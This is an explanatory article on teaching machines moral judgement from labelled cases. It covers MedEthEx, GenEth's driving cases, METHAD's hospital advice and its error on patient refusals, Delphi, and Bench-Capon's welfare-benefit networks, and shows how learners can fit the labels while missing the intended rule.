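# Machine learning of human values from labelled cases

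## What does it mean to learn values from labelled cases?

Machine learning of human values from labelled cases is an approach in artificial intelligence and machine ethics in which a computer program learns to judge moral situations from examples that people have already judged. Each example, or case, describes one situation, such as a patient refusing an operation or a driver who keeps drifting out of the lane. The description records the interests at stake, meaning anything that can go better or worse for someone affected, such as health, safety or having a choice respected. Each case also has a label, the verdict on what ought to be done ("permissible", "treat", "A is better than B"). The program is meant to learn the norm behind the labels, which is the rule or weighing of interests that determines the right verdict in every case, including cases nobody has judged. Researchers disagree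 about whether a program can learn such a norm this way.

Learning values from labelled cases is attractive because people often agree on what to do in a particular case without being able to state the rule they are following. Anderson and Anderson (2014), whose program *GenEth* derives ethical principles from cases, start from the premise that ethicists agree on the right action in many dilemmas, but do not measure this agreement. Officials who closed and reopened schools during the Covid-19 pandemic may likewise have had a rule for trading one group's welfare against another's, but such rules usually stay implicit, as Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) remark in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*.

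Even rules that people can state may conflict with each other. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, give the example of lying to protect a loved one's feelings. It is wrong to lie and wrong to hurt the people one loves, and neither rule determines which should take priority. They add that learning from many people's verdicts leaves researchers less room to build in their own moral views. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that somebody still has to decide whose verdicts to include, and that this is a moral decision too. Gabriel is right, but the main attraction of learning from cases remains, which is that people may agree more easily on a thousand cases than on one principle.

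The standard technique is supervised learning. A developer collects cases, each consisting of inputs (the facts or scores recorded about it, also called features) and a label. Training adjusts a mathematical function until it returns the label, or something close to it, when given a case's inputs. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of tumour detection, in which pathologists label images of stained tissue as healthy or abnormal and the program learns to map each image to its label. The paper notes that labels are harder to obtain in ethics because moral situations rarely have an objectively correct solution.

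A function that only stored the answers would fit the training cases perfectly but be useless on new ones. Developers therefore hold out some labelled cases, run the trained function on them, and count how often its output matches the label. A high score shows that the function has learned a pattern that holds beyond the training cases. Several patterns may score equally well on this test, and most of the dispute is about what follows from that.

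### Four ways to write down interests

A program can respond only to what is in the description of a case, so the choice of inputs matters before any learning starts. Researchers have used four main kinds of input.

Some labels are scores for how far an action satisfies or violates a duty. Anderson and Anderson represent each action as a row of whole numbers, positive for a duty satisfied and negative for a duty violated. In one of their cases, a driver is weaving in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, and the car's computer could take over. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. The two actions score the same on three further duties, which concern collisions, speed and harm to persons. The preferred verdict is to take control, so the program receives the difference between the two rows,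 which is 2 points better on lane-keeping and 2 points worse on autonomy. A person has already made the moral judgements about which duties matter and how badly each action violates them, which leaves the program to learn how to weigh the duties against each other.

Another approach records the welfare of each person affected. Pardeshi and colleagues describe two policies for two people, one giving them 3 and 0 units of welfare and the other giving them 1 each. A norm that adds up welfare ranks the unequal policy higher, by 3 to 2. A norm that counts only the worst-off person's welfare ranks the equal one higher, by 1 to 0. Norms can also disagree when the totals are equal. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) compares an outcome worth 2 to everybody with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. Adding the figures gives a tie, but multiplying them, a norm known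 as Nash welfare, ranks the even outcome higher (for two people, by 4 to 3). With data like these, the learner is given each person's interests and has to learn how to combine them, but someone must first estimate the welfare figures, which is the hard part.

Often a developer has data only on people's attributes, and a reader would have to infer their interests. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) describes pairs of patients by age, drinking habit and number of dependents, and asks which patient should receive a transplant. Age might matter because a younger patient stands to gain more years of life, and dependents because other people rely on the patient. The reason an attribute matters affects how it should count. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed twenty members of the public about such choices. Ten of them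 applied cut-offs or other non-linear adjustments to an attribute, depending on when and why they thought it relevant. A program that gives every extra year of age the same weight could not reproduce these adjustments.

Finally, the description may be ordinary text. Jiang and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly from crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi responds "it's wrong" to killing a bear, "it's okay" to killing a bear to save a child, and "it's wrong" to killing a bear to please a child. Its output matched the label on 92.8 percent of held-out examples. The ETHICS dataset is also widely used, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes it as more than 130,000 written scenarios covering justice, duty, virtue, utility and commonsense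 morality. Text can include details that no one thought to turn into a score, but nobody has marked which words describe interests, so the model has to distinguish them from the rest of the sentence.

### The patient who refuses

An example shows the difficulty that all four encodings share. Suppose a hospital trains a program on two inputs: how much a patient would benefit from a treatment and whether the patient consents. Every training case is either a patient who would benefit a lot and consents, labelled "treat", or a patient who would benefit little and refuses, labelled "do not treat".

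| Benefit | Consent | Training label | "Treat if the benefit is large" | "Treat if the patient consents" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| Small | No | Do not treat | Do not treat | Do not treat |
| Large | No | None | Treat | Do not treat |
| Small | Yes | None | Do not treat | Treat |

Both rules fit every training case. They disagree about a patient who would benefit greatly but refuses, so that patient is a separating case. According to Meier and colleagues, most ethicists hold that doctors must respect a competent patient's refusal even when the patient will die as a result. If that is the intended norm, then benefit is a shortcut here, meaning an input that predicts the label in training but doesn't make the verdict right. Nothing in the two columns of inputs identifies it as a shortcut. In cases about toddlers who object to an injection, benefit might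 be the better guide and the child's protest the misleading input.

When several norms fit every labelled case, the problem is called underdetermination. More rules fit here than the two in the table. Two yes-or-no inputs give four kinds of patient, and a rule gives one of two verdicts for each, so there are sixteen possible rules. If a learner can represent all sixteen, they make up its hypothesis space, the set of norms it can choose from. The training labels fix the verdict for two kinds of patient, which leaves four rules: treat if the benefit is large, treat if the patient consents, treat only if both hold, and treat if either does. Suppose the hospital now adds a patient who would benefit greatly but refuses, with the label "do not treat". This eliminates the benefit rule and the "either" rule. The consent rule and the "both" rule still fit, and the learner needs a labelled case of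 a patient who consents to a treatment of little benefit to choose between them.

Many programs weigh their inputs instead of applying a yes-or-no rule, and they have the same gap. Let *b* be 1 for a large benefit and −1 for a small one, and let *c* be 1 for consent and −1 for refusal. The program recommends treatment when *wb* + (1 − *w*)*c* is above zero, where *w*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on benefit. In every training case *b* equals *c*, so the sum is *b* whatever the value of *w*, and the cases don't determine *w*. For the patient who would gain much but refuses, the sum is 2*w* − 1, so the program recommends treatment only if *w* is greater than one half.

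Held-out cases help only if they contain something that the training cases lack. Usually they don't, because developers draw both from the same mix, called the training distribution. A million more patients of the two original kinds would leave every surviving rule with a perfect score. Even when cases that separate the rules occur, they may be too rare to affect the result noticeably. If one patient in a hundred would gain much but refuses, and the labels otherwise follow the original pattern, the benefit rule still agrees with 99 percent of the held-out labels. METHAD, the hospital advisory program that Meier and colleagues built, made the same error as the benefit rule, and Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, attributes it to too few such refusals in the training data.

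The problem is familiar outside ethics. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, retells an old parable about a program built to spot tanks hidden in woodland. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny day, so the program learned to sort them by brightness. It did extremely well on held-out photographs and badly on new ones. Someone can take more photographs on a different day, but it is less obvious what a representative sample of moral situations would be. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a reply to an early account of Delphi, doubts that anyone knows how to tell whether a collection of moral situations is representative.

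### Predicting verdicts, finding the norm, acting on it

People who talk about teaching values to a machine may have any of three aims in mind, and achieving one does not guarantee achieving the others.

The most modest aim is to predict the verdicts people would give. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi this way and release its training judgments without endorsing them as correct. For this purpose, a shortcut is harmless as long as its predictions stay accurate. The benefit rule, with its 99 percent accuracy, would predict the hospital's labels respectably well.

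Finding the norm behind the verdicts requires more, because the program must be right about the refusing patient for the correct reason. Keswani and colleagues observe that most earlier work checks whether a person and a program reach the same judgment and pays little attention to whether they reach it in the same way. In 1951 the philosopher John Rawls had already proposed collecting people's judgments on many cases and looking for the pattern that would explain them, a proposal Jiang and colleagues cite as Delphi's forerunner. There is also a practical reason to want the norm. According to *What is ambitious value learning?*, a system that imitates people can at best match them, whereas one that has learned what they care about could do better than they do by their own standards. Gabriel cautions that the pattern in people's verdicts could itself be mistaken, so recovering it exactly would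 not be enough to learn what ought to be done.

A system may represent a norm accurately and still not act on it. Soares compares this with how people regard contraception. They understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they don't conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make a similar point in *Beyond Verdicts* about language models, whose grasp of moral concepts does not predict whether their behaviour conforms to them. Of the 69 papers they surveyed on models' ethical competence, all but one tested verdicts, so these papers provide much more evidence about prediction than about the other two aims.

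Value learning is the proposal that an AI system should infer people's values from evidence, rather than being given a finished list, and then act on what it infers. This evidence can include labelled cases and the choices people make.

Choices are also incomplete evidence of what people value. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper, Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from the shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. Some values never show in a person's behaviour. Most people would rather not have a scorpion in the bedroom, but few have ever had to act on that preference, so a system meant to respect it has to predict it from other information about them.

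## What have programs learned from cases in which experts scored the interests?

A program gets the most help when an expert has already scored every interest in a case, so that it only has to learn how to weigh them. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson built two such programs. MedEthEx advises on patients who refuse treatment, and its successor, GenEth, can work in any domain an ethicist chooses. A group at the Technical University of Munich later built METHAD for a wider range of hospital cases.

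All three programs are small, and the largest learned from 69 cases. But the Andersons published the complete rules their programs learned, so anyone can test them on new cases by hand.

### Four patients who refused treatment

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that handles a single question. When a competent adult has refused a treatment that a health professional recommended, should the professional try again to change the patient's mind or accept the refusal as final? Forcing the treatment on the patient is not an option.

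The answer depends on the duties to avoid harm, to provide benefit and to respect the patient's autonomy. An ethicist scores both actions on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Trying again always scores −1 on autonomy. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the professional believes the patient decided fully autonomously, and +1 if the professional has doubts, for instance because the patient is in pain or misinformed. Three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy give 18 possible cases.

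The program learned from four of them. Each number in the table is the better action's score on a duty minus the worse action's score, so a negative number means the duty favours the worse action.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Better action | Avoiding harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, on long-standing religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
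| A drug that would only ease some symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on his face, apparently because of depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming, a technique that searches for logical rules covering every positive example and no negative one. Here the rules are lists of minimum leads. One action ranks above another if its leads meet all the conditions in at least one of these clauses:

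- autonomy at least 3
- avoiding harm at least −1, benefit at least −3 and autonomy at least −1
- avoiding harm at least 1 and autonomy at least −2
- benefit at least 3 and autonomy at least −2

Under the learned clauses, the professional should challenge a refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause some harm or give up a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that the clauses also cover the correct action in the 14 cases left out of training. Checking all 18 cases confirms that the clauses never rank each action above the other.

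No fixed set of weights could have done this. Suppose the program multiplied each lead by a weight and added up the results, with weights *h* for avoiding harm, *b* for benefit and *a* for autonomy, and *a* above zero. The religious patient's case requires 3*a* to be greater than 4*h* + 4*b*. The chemotherapy case requires 2*h* + 2*b* to be greater than 2*a*, which makes 4*h* + 4*b* greater than 4*a*. Together, these require 3*a* to be greater than 4*a*, which is impossible when *a* is above zero. Under the norm, a fully autonomous refusal is decisive, whatever the harm, while a doubtful refusal is one consideration among several. Unlike a weighted sum of these scores, a clause can express that difference.

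Once somebody has judged a refusal fully autonomous and given it the extra point, the first clause of MedEthEx's rule decides the case. Hooker and Kim argue in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* that such scores cannot represent autonomy properly. They imagine a company that uses false testimony to send a manager to prison because this will please its shareholders. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one unit of benefit, they argue, the violation of the manager's autonomy would have to score −10,001 to prevent this, yet −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. Their objection works against a program that adds up its scores, but MedEthEx doesn't add them, and a lead of 3 on autonomy wins however much benefit is on the other side. Still, the program has no account of what autonomy is and depends on the person who enters the score.

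MedEthEx also had to extrapolate to most of the combinations of duties it classified. Three duties with nine possible leads each make 729 combinations, only a few of which can arise in this dilemma. Anderson and colleagues call some of the space the clauses cover "somewhat speculative", since the program assumes an area is safe until a negative case turns up in it. They also acknowledge that other sets of clauses would cover all the positive cases. MedEthEx found this set because its search favours clauses that restrict as few duties as possible. The result was right for all 18 patients, partly because an ethicist had chosen four very informative ones.

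### GenEth and the driving cases

MedEthEx started with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale for each. GenEth builds both through a dialogue with an ethicist, who enters a case, names the features that matter, says how strongly each is present and gives the verdict. The program then infers a duty to increase or reduce each feature.

Anderson and Anderson illustrate the method with six cases in which a car could take control from its driver, including one in which the driver weaves in and out of the lane. For each of the five duties, the table gives the better action's score minus the other action's score. "Harm" in the table means the prevention of harm to persons.

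| Case | Situation | Better action | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | The driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver alone | 0 | 0 | +2 | −2 | +2 |
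| 4 | The driver brakes for a bale of hay, with a vehicle close behind that will hit the car | Take control | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +4 |
| 5 | The driver is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | +4 | 0 |
| 6 | The driver is about to hit a person and has not begun to brake | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Each row is a positive case. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and produces a negative case, which the learned principle must not cover. GenEth starts by setting the minimum lead on each duty as low as the scale allows, so its first principle covers every case. It then raises these minimums step by step until the principle covers no negative cases. If the principle stops covering a positive case, the program adds another clause that covers it.

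In case 1, the positive case has a lead of +2 on autonomy and the negative case has a lead of −2. Raising the lower bound on autonomy from −2 to −1 is enough to exclude the negative case. The principle is then just "autonomy at least −1", with no condition on any other duty.

Case 2 does not fit this principle, because the better action has an autonomy lead of −2. GenEth tightens its clause for case 1 to require at least −1 on both lane and autonomy, and adds another clause, "lane at least 1". Case 3 adds two duties, speed and harm, but the clauses already give the right answer, so the principle stays the same.

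In case 4 the stakes are higher, and the ethicist widens the scales for collision and harm. The program now needs three clauses:

- lane at least 1
- collision at least 1
- lane at least −1, autonomy at least −1 and harm at least −3

The −3 in the last clause is the loosest bound that excludes the negative version of case 4, which has a harm lead of −4. An action can therefore be as much as three points worse on harm and still rank above its alternative.

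This principle fits all of the first four cases but gets the next two wrong. In case 5, it leaves the reckless speeder alone. In case 6, leaving the driver alone is 2 points better than taking control on autonomy and 2 points worse on harm, which satisfies the last clause. Taking control satisfies none of the clauses, so the principle would let the driver run the person over. The paper reports neither result, but both follow from its published clauses.

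After all six cases, GenEth arrives at five clauses:

- lane at least 1
- collision at least 1
- harm at least 1
- speed at least 1 and harm at least −1
- lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1

Anderson and Anderson give a sensible enough summary of the learned principles: staying in lane is important, and the car should avoid collisions and harm to people and prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. Their summary leaves out what happens when these aims conflict.

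### A person in the road

The test below applies the Andersons' four-case and six-case principles to a pair of actions they did not consider, with scores and a calculation made for this report. A car is heading towards a person. Action 1 stays in lane and hits the person, while action 2 swerves out of the lane and misses. Staying scores +1 on lane and −2 on harm, and swerving scores −1 on lane and +2 on harm. The two actions score equally on everything else, including collision, because the Andersons' case 6 also counts hitting a person only as harm.

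Action 1's lead over action 2 is (0, +2, 0, 0, −4) for collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, respectively. Reversing the signs gives action 2's lead over action 1.

| Principle learned from | Does action 1 rank above action 2? | Does action 2 rank above action 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Four cases | Yes, because lane is at least 1 | No |
| Six cases | Yes, because lane is at least 1 | Yes, because harm is at least 1 |

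The four-case principle ranks staying in lane and hitting the person strictly above swerving. The six-case principle ranks each action above the other, so it gives the car no reason to swerve.

The error comes from the clause "lane at least 1". The program learned it from case 2, in which the driver was weaving about on an empty road and only autonomy counted against taking control. None of the six cases sets lane-keeping against a person's safety, so the program could fit them all without limiting the clause. Choosing the action that scores higher on lane-keeping is a shortcut that is reliable only when nobody is in the car's way.

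Including autonomy in this pair would not change the results, even though the Andersons' dilemma is always about overriding a driver. If the driver is the one staying in lane, action 1 gains a lead of 2 on autonomy, and both principles give the same results as before.

Another possible defence is that the six-case principle merely reports a tie. GenEth does begin by treating all actions as equally good, and it expresses this by ranking every action above every other. But the ties in the six-case principle don't behave like ties. Take three actions that are equal on collision and speed:

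- Action A overrides the driver and is neutral on lane and harm, so it scores 0 on lane, −1 on autonomy and 0 on harm.
- Action B respects the driver's wishes and prevents some harm but leaves the lane, so it scores −1, +1 and +1.
- Action C respects the driver's wishes and is neutral on the rest, so it scores 0, +1 and 0.

Under the six-case clauses, A ties with B and B ties with C, but C is strictly better than A. Anderson and Anderson want a car or robot to use the principle to sort its possible actions from best to worst, and these clauses can't sort A, B and C consistently.

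The Andersons describe any verdict on an untested case as provisional, and their earlier paper on GenEth explains why with an example that uses a single duty. Suppose the better action in the only training case leads by 2 on that duty. The program learns a lower bound of −1, which is enough to exclude the worse action's lead of −2. This bound correctly covers a new case with a lead of 1, but it also covers a lead of 0, where neither action is better. Adding a case with a lead of 0 to the training set lets the program raise the bound to 1.

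They also point out that people can inspect the clauses. When a machine acts, its user can see which clause applied and trace it to the training cases that produced it. This is an advantage over a large neural network, whose internal numbers have no labels. The calculation above takes a few minutes because the rules are explicit, and finding the same fault in such a network would be much harder.

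Their other reply is that contradictions lead to improvements. In the same paper, an ethicist trains GenEth to decide whether a medication-reminder system should notify an overseer when a patient doesn't take a drug. If the patient declines the drug and stands to lose only a small benefit, the system should not notify the overseer. The ethicist then enters a case in which the patient stands to lose the same small benefit but doesn't respond, and the system should notify the overseer. The two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts. GenEth flags the conflict and prompts the ethicist to change a verdict, widen a scale or name a feature that distinguishes the cases. The ethicist names interaction with the patient, and the program adds a duty to maximise it.

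This check would not catch the person in the road, because that pair's scores match none of the six training cases. As another safeguard, GenEth requests cases involving combinations of duties that its principle does not yet cover, and this might prompt an ethicist to think of swerving. Once somebody enters the pair with the verdict "swerve", the program has to restrict the lane clause. If it raises the bound on harm by the smallest amount that works, as it did after case 4, the clause becomes "lane at least 1 and harm at least −3". The car would then swerve to avoid the person. But if the person were likely to suffer a milder injury, giving a harm lead of −2, each action would again rank above the other, and the ethicist would need to add another case.

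The learning method also affects how many untrained cases a rule covers. Anderson and Anderson tried their driving cases with decision trees, which sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, and the resulting rule covered fewer untrained cases than GenEth's clauses. The labels were the same, so the difference came from the method. Anderson and Anderson count GenEth's wider coverage as an advantage, and it is one when the extra verdicts are correct.

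### The Ethical Turing Test

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test". An ethicist and the program each choose the better action in the same dilemma, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. They asked five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, treatment refusals, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 percent, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

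About 60 percent of the questions came from the training cases. GenEth's method guarantees that its principle reproduces every training verdict, so on those questions the test measured whether other ethicists agreed with the labels. The approach depends on such agreement, but these questions could not test whether the principle generalises to new cases. For assisted driving, the test used all six training cases and only two new questions. One was about a driver going slightly over the speed limit, and the other was about a driver braking for a bale of hay with nobody following.

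One of the five ethicists also worked on the project, and agreed with the program every time. The four outsiders agreed with it on 95 out of 112 answers, or 85 percent. Individually, they disagreed with it on three, three, four and seven questions. The topic they disputed most was whether to try again to persuade a patient who refuses treatment, the question that MedEthEx had addressed.

The results support the modest conclusion that ethicists broadly agree on short, clear dilemmas and that GenEth can turn their verdicts into rules that usually agree with them on similar dilemmas. A question in which staying in the lane would endanger someone's life would have better tested whether GenEth had found the norm.

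*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later described a simulated robot and a real one that use a principle derived from cases to choose their actions in eldercare.

### METHAD and the hospital ethics committee

MedEthEx dealt with only one kind of refusal. METHAD, short for Medical Ethics Advisor, covers more of the dilemmas that hospital ethics committees see. It recommends for or against a medical intervention in cases that include abortion, children's consent, futile treatment and the withdrawal of life support. Meier and colleagues based it on three standard principles of medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm and respecting autonomy. They left out a fourth principle, justice, because countries and philosophers disagree about how to distribute medical resources fairly.

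A user describes each case to METHAD with up to 20 inputs. For benefit, these include how much the treatment might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely that is, and what would happen without the treatment. The inputs for harm match these, with one more for the patient's willingness to take the risk. For autonomy, the user rates the patient's capacity to decide on a four-step scale from "not capable" to "fully capable" and enters whether the patient is an adult. If capacity is impaired, the user also enters how well any written instructions fit the present decision and how well a surrogate knows the patient's wishes.

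The inputs feed into a fuzzy cognitive map, a network in which a person assigns each node a meaning, such as capacity or autonomy. Connections between the nodes can be positive or negative, and strong or weak. At each step, for each node, the program multiplies the values of the nodes that influence it by the strengths of their connections and adds up the results. An S-shaped function converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The program repeats this until the values settle, and reads its recommendation from an output node, where 0 means strong opposition to the intervention and 1 means strong support.

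Ethicists chose which nodes to connect, and a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, set the strengths of the connections. The algorithm starts with many random sets of strengths and tests each on the training cases. It then makes new sets from those whose results came closest to the labels, adding some random changes, and repeats the process until the results stop improving.

Meier and colleagues took their labels from published collections of the sort of cases that ethics committees discuss. They rejected court judgments because what is legal is not always ethical, and opinion surveys because they are too crude for detailed clinical cases. The source often included a suggested solution. Where it didn't, the institute's ethicists supplied the decision they thought a committee would most likely make, so the aim was to predict committees' verdicts.

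The researchers had 69 cases in the end. They trained METHAD on two thirds of them and tested it on the rest, and did this three times with different splits. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten models for each split and averaged the results. Counting any output of 0.5 or more as support for the intervention, METHAD agreed with the label in 92 percent of training cases and 75 percent of held-out cases. Its outputs differed from the labels by an average of 0.11 on training cases and 0.23 on held-out cases. Performance varied widely by type of case.

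| Type of case | Number of cases | Agreement in training | Agreement on held-out cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
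| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

Some of these groups, especially mental health, are too small to support any conclusion. The overall drop from 92 to 75 percent is more informative, since it means that part of what METHAD learned applied only to the training cases. This is expected, because the map has 54 connections and each round of training used about 46 cases, so many different sets of connection strengths could fit the labels about equally well.

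The 75 percent figure may be slightly too high, because some held-out cases may have had near-copies in the training data. The researchers had added altered versions of some cases, each with a single input changed. They describe balancing the splits by type of case, but don't mention keeping all versions of a case in the same split.

### Why METHAD overrode patients who refused

During development, when competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, METHAD's score for treating them anyway was consistently 0.3 to 0.6 above the label. Meier and colleagues mention the textbook example of Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. If the label for such a patient were 0.1, an output 0.6 too high would be 0.7, which would mean recommending the transfusion by force.

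METHAD's inputs included the patient's capacity and wishes, so it had the relevant facts. But Meier explains that patients usually want treatments that would help them a lot, so benefit and autonomy supported the same decision in the vast majority of training cases.

When patients rarely refuse treatment that would benefit them, ignoring consent adds little to a program's average error. For example, twenty patients might all stand to benefit greatly from treatment. Nineteen consent, with a label of 0.9, and one refuses, with a label of 0.1. A program that ignored consent would have to give all twenty the same output, and 0.86 would minimise its squared error. It would be wrong by only 0.04 for each of the nineteen, but by 0.76 for the one who refuses. Its average error would be about 0.08, which is smaller than the 0.11 that METHAD achieved in training, so a developer who looked only at the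 average would not notice the problem.

The researchers noticed the error because they knew how a committee would treat these patients. They reduced it by adding variations of cases in which autonomy was the deciding factor. In one example, a competent patient refuses life-saving treatment. METHAD's output first rises sharply in response to the medical benefit, then falls in response to the refusal, and ends as advice not to treat. In the published results, METHAD performed best on refusals, although there were only 11 such cases and each test set contained just three or four of them.

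MedEthEx had avoided this mistake sixteen years earlier with far less data. One of its four training cases involved a man who refused a life-saving antibiotic on religious grounds, and the program had to find a clause that covered him. A method that must fit every case exactly can't ignore a rare one to improve its average performance, but a single wrong label would influence the rule just as much as a correct one. For both programs, it was important that a person include the case in which benefit and autonomy conflict. That is easier when somebody already knows the norm, and researchers have since designed whole training sets around a rule they had fixed in advance.

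### What critics made of METHAD

The *American Journal of Bioethics* published several responses alongside the METHAD paper in 2022. Coin and Dubljević (2022) argue in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* that the program is biased towards intervention. They object that its output scale has no neutral midpoint, and that the program counts consequences twice, as benefits and as harms, but leaves out fairness. They add that many inputs are subjective, so two clinicians could describe the same patient differently and receive different advice.

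The complaint about the midpoint seems overstated, since a threshold of 0.5 favours intervention only when the output is exactly 0.5. Meier and colleagues also show users the number itself so that they can recognise borderline cases. But the refusal error was a bias towards intervention, whatever its cause. The held-out score doesn't protect against subjective inputs either, because the same team entered the values for both the training and test cases. Having an independent team score the same 69 patients would have been a useful check. Coin and Dubljević prefer to score the agent, the deed and the consequences separately, with zero reserved for missing information. They would begin by letting machines decide only when all three point the same way. This is cautious, but such cases are also the least useful for learning how a program handles conflict.

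*The AI Needed for Ethical Decision Making Does Not Exist* (2022) criticises the problem as poorly defined and questions how varied and representative the sources of the cases were. *Automating Justice* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) treats building in justice, the principle that METHAD omits, as an ethical responsibility of the field. A wider question is whether any fixed list of inputs could be long enough.

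Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu (2022), in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making*, contrast clinical ethics with medical imaging. A good diagnosis finds cancer if and only if the patient has cancer. In clinical ethics, they argue, accuracy is only one of two goals a good decision must meet. A program could match every committee verdict and still fall short, so an agreement rate of 75 or even 100 percent would not show whether its decisions meet both goals.

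METHAD is not much closer to clinical use. In 2026, Meier still puts its accuracy on unseen cases at 75 percent and writes that clinical use would require a much higher figure. He compares it with an early version of ChatGPT, which researchers asked in 2023 about a woman in labour who refuses a caesarean section. The chatbot treated overriding her refusal for her own sake as equivalent to overriding it for the baby's, so, like METHAD, it failed to respect a competent refusal that affects only the patient. Meier warns against assuming that later chatbots have the same fault. He would like a tool that combines METHAD's definite, inspectable scores with a chatbot's ability to explain itself in words. Until such a tool exists and is much more accurate, he would leave the decisions to people.

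## Can a learner predict the labels and still miss the rule?

METHAD's developers knew the right verdict on a competent refusal, but for most moral cases nobody has written down the norm, so there is nothing to compare a trained program with. Researchers in artificial intelligence and law avoid this problem by starting with a known rule. They use it to label invented cases, train a program on the cases and labels alone, and then check whether the program has learned the rule. The rules come from law and are far simpler than most moral norms, but the program has to learn them from labelled cases, as a program trained on ethicists' verdicts does.

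### A welfare benefit with six conditions

Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented a benefit that covers a pensioner's expenses for visiting a spouse in hospital. A claimant qualifies by meeting all six of these conditions:

- being of pensionable age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men
- having paid contributions in at least four of the last five years
- being the patient's spouse
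- not being absent from the UK
- having no more than £3,000 in capital
- living within a certain distance of the hospital if the patient is an in-patient, or beyond that distance if the patient is an out-patient (later versions of the experiment use 50 miles)

Twelve inputs describe the facts that matter. Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones, since a developer who doesn't know the rule might well include every fact available. The age and distance conditions are the hardest to learn because each depends on a combination of inputs. A claimant's sex matters only between the ages of 60 and 65, and living far from the hospital helps some claimants but disqualifies others.

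Bench-Capon generated 2,400 training cases, half of them eligible. The 1,200 ineligible claimants came in six groups of 200, with each group failing a particular condition. Their other details were random, so most failed several conditions. He trained three neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections. The networks had one, two and three hidden layers between the inputs and the output, and classified 99.25, 98.90 and 98.75 percent of 2,000 new cases correctly.

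Bench-Capon then took claimants who met every condition except possibly the one about age, and varied their age from 0 to 100. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. In the networks with one and two hidden layers, it stayed close to 1 at every age, so even young children would have qualified for a pensioners' benefit. The output of the network with three hidden layers did vary with age, but the threshold was much too low and differed by 15 years between men and women instead of five. This network also had the lowest test score. Distance made no difference to the output of any of the three networks, and Bench-Capon wrote that the age and distance conditions were "simply guessed to be satisfied".

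### How checking four conditions scores 99 percent

A program can do well without these two conditions because an ineligible claimant usually fails other conditions too. Suppose a program checks only whether the claimant is the patient's spouse. It rejects the 200 claimants designed to fail that condition, and also about half of the other 1,000 ineligible claimants, because they happen not to be spouses either. Bench-Capon extended this estimate to more conditions, assuming that random details fail any given condition half the time.

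| Conditions checked | Ineligible claimants rejected, out of 1,200 | All cases classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

He gives the last figure as 98.95 percent, almost exactly what the networks achieved. Learning the remaining two conditions would have corrected only 25 more cases out of 2,400.

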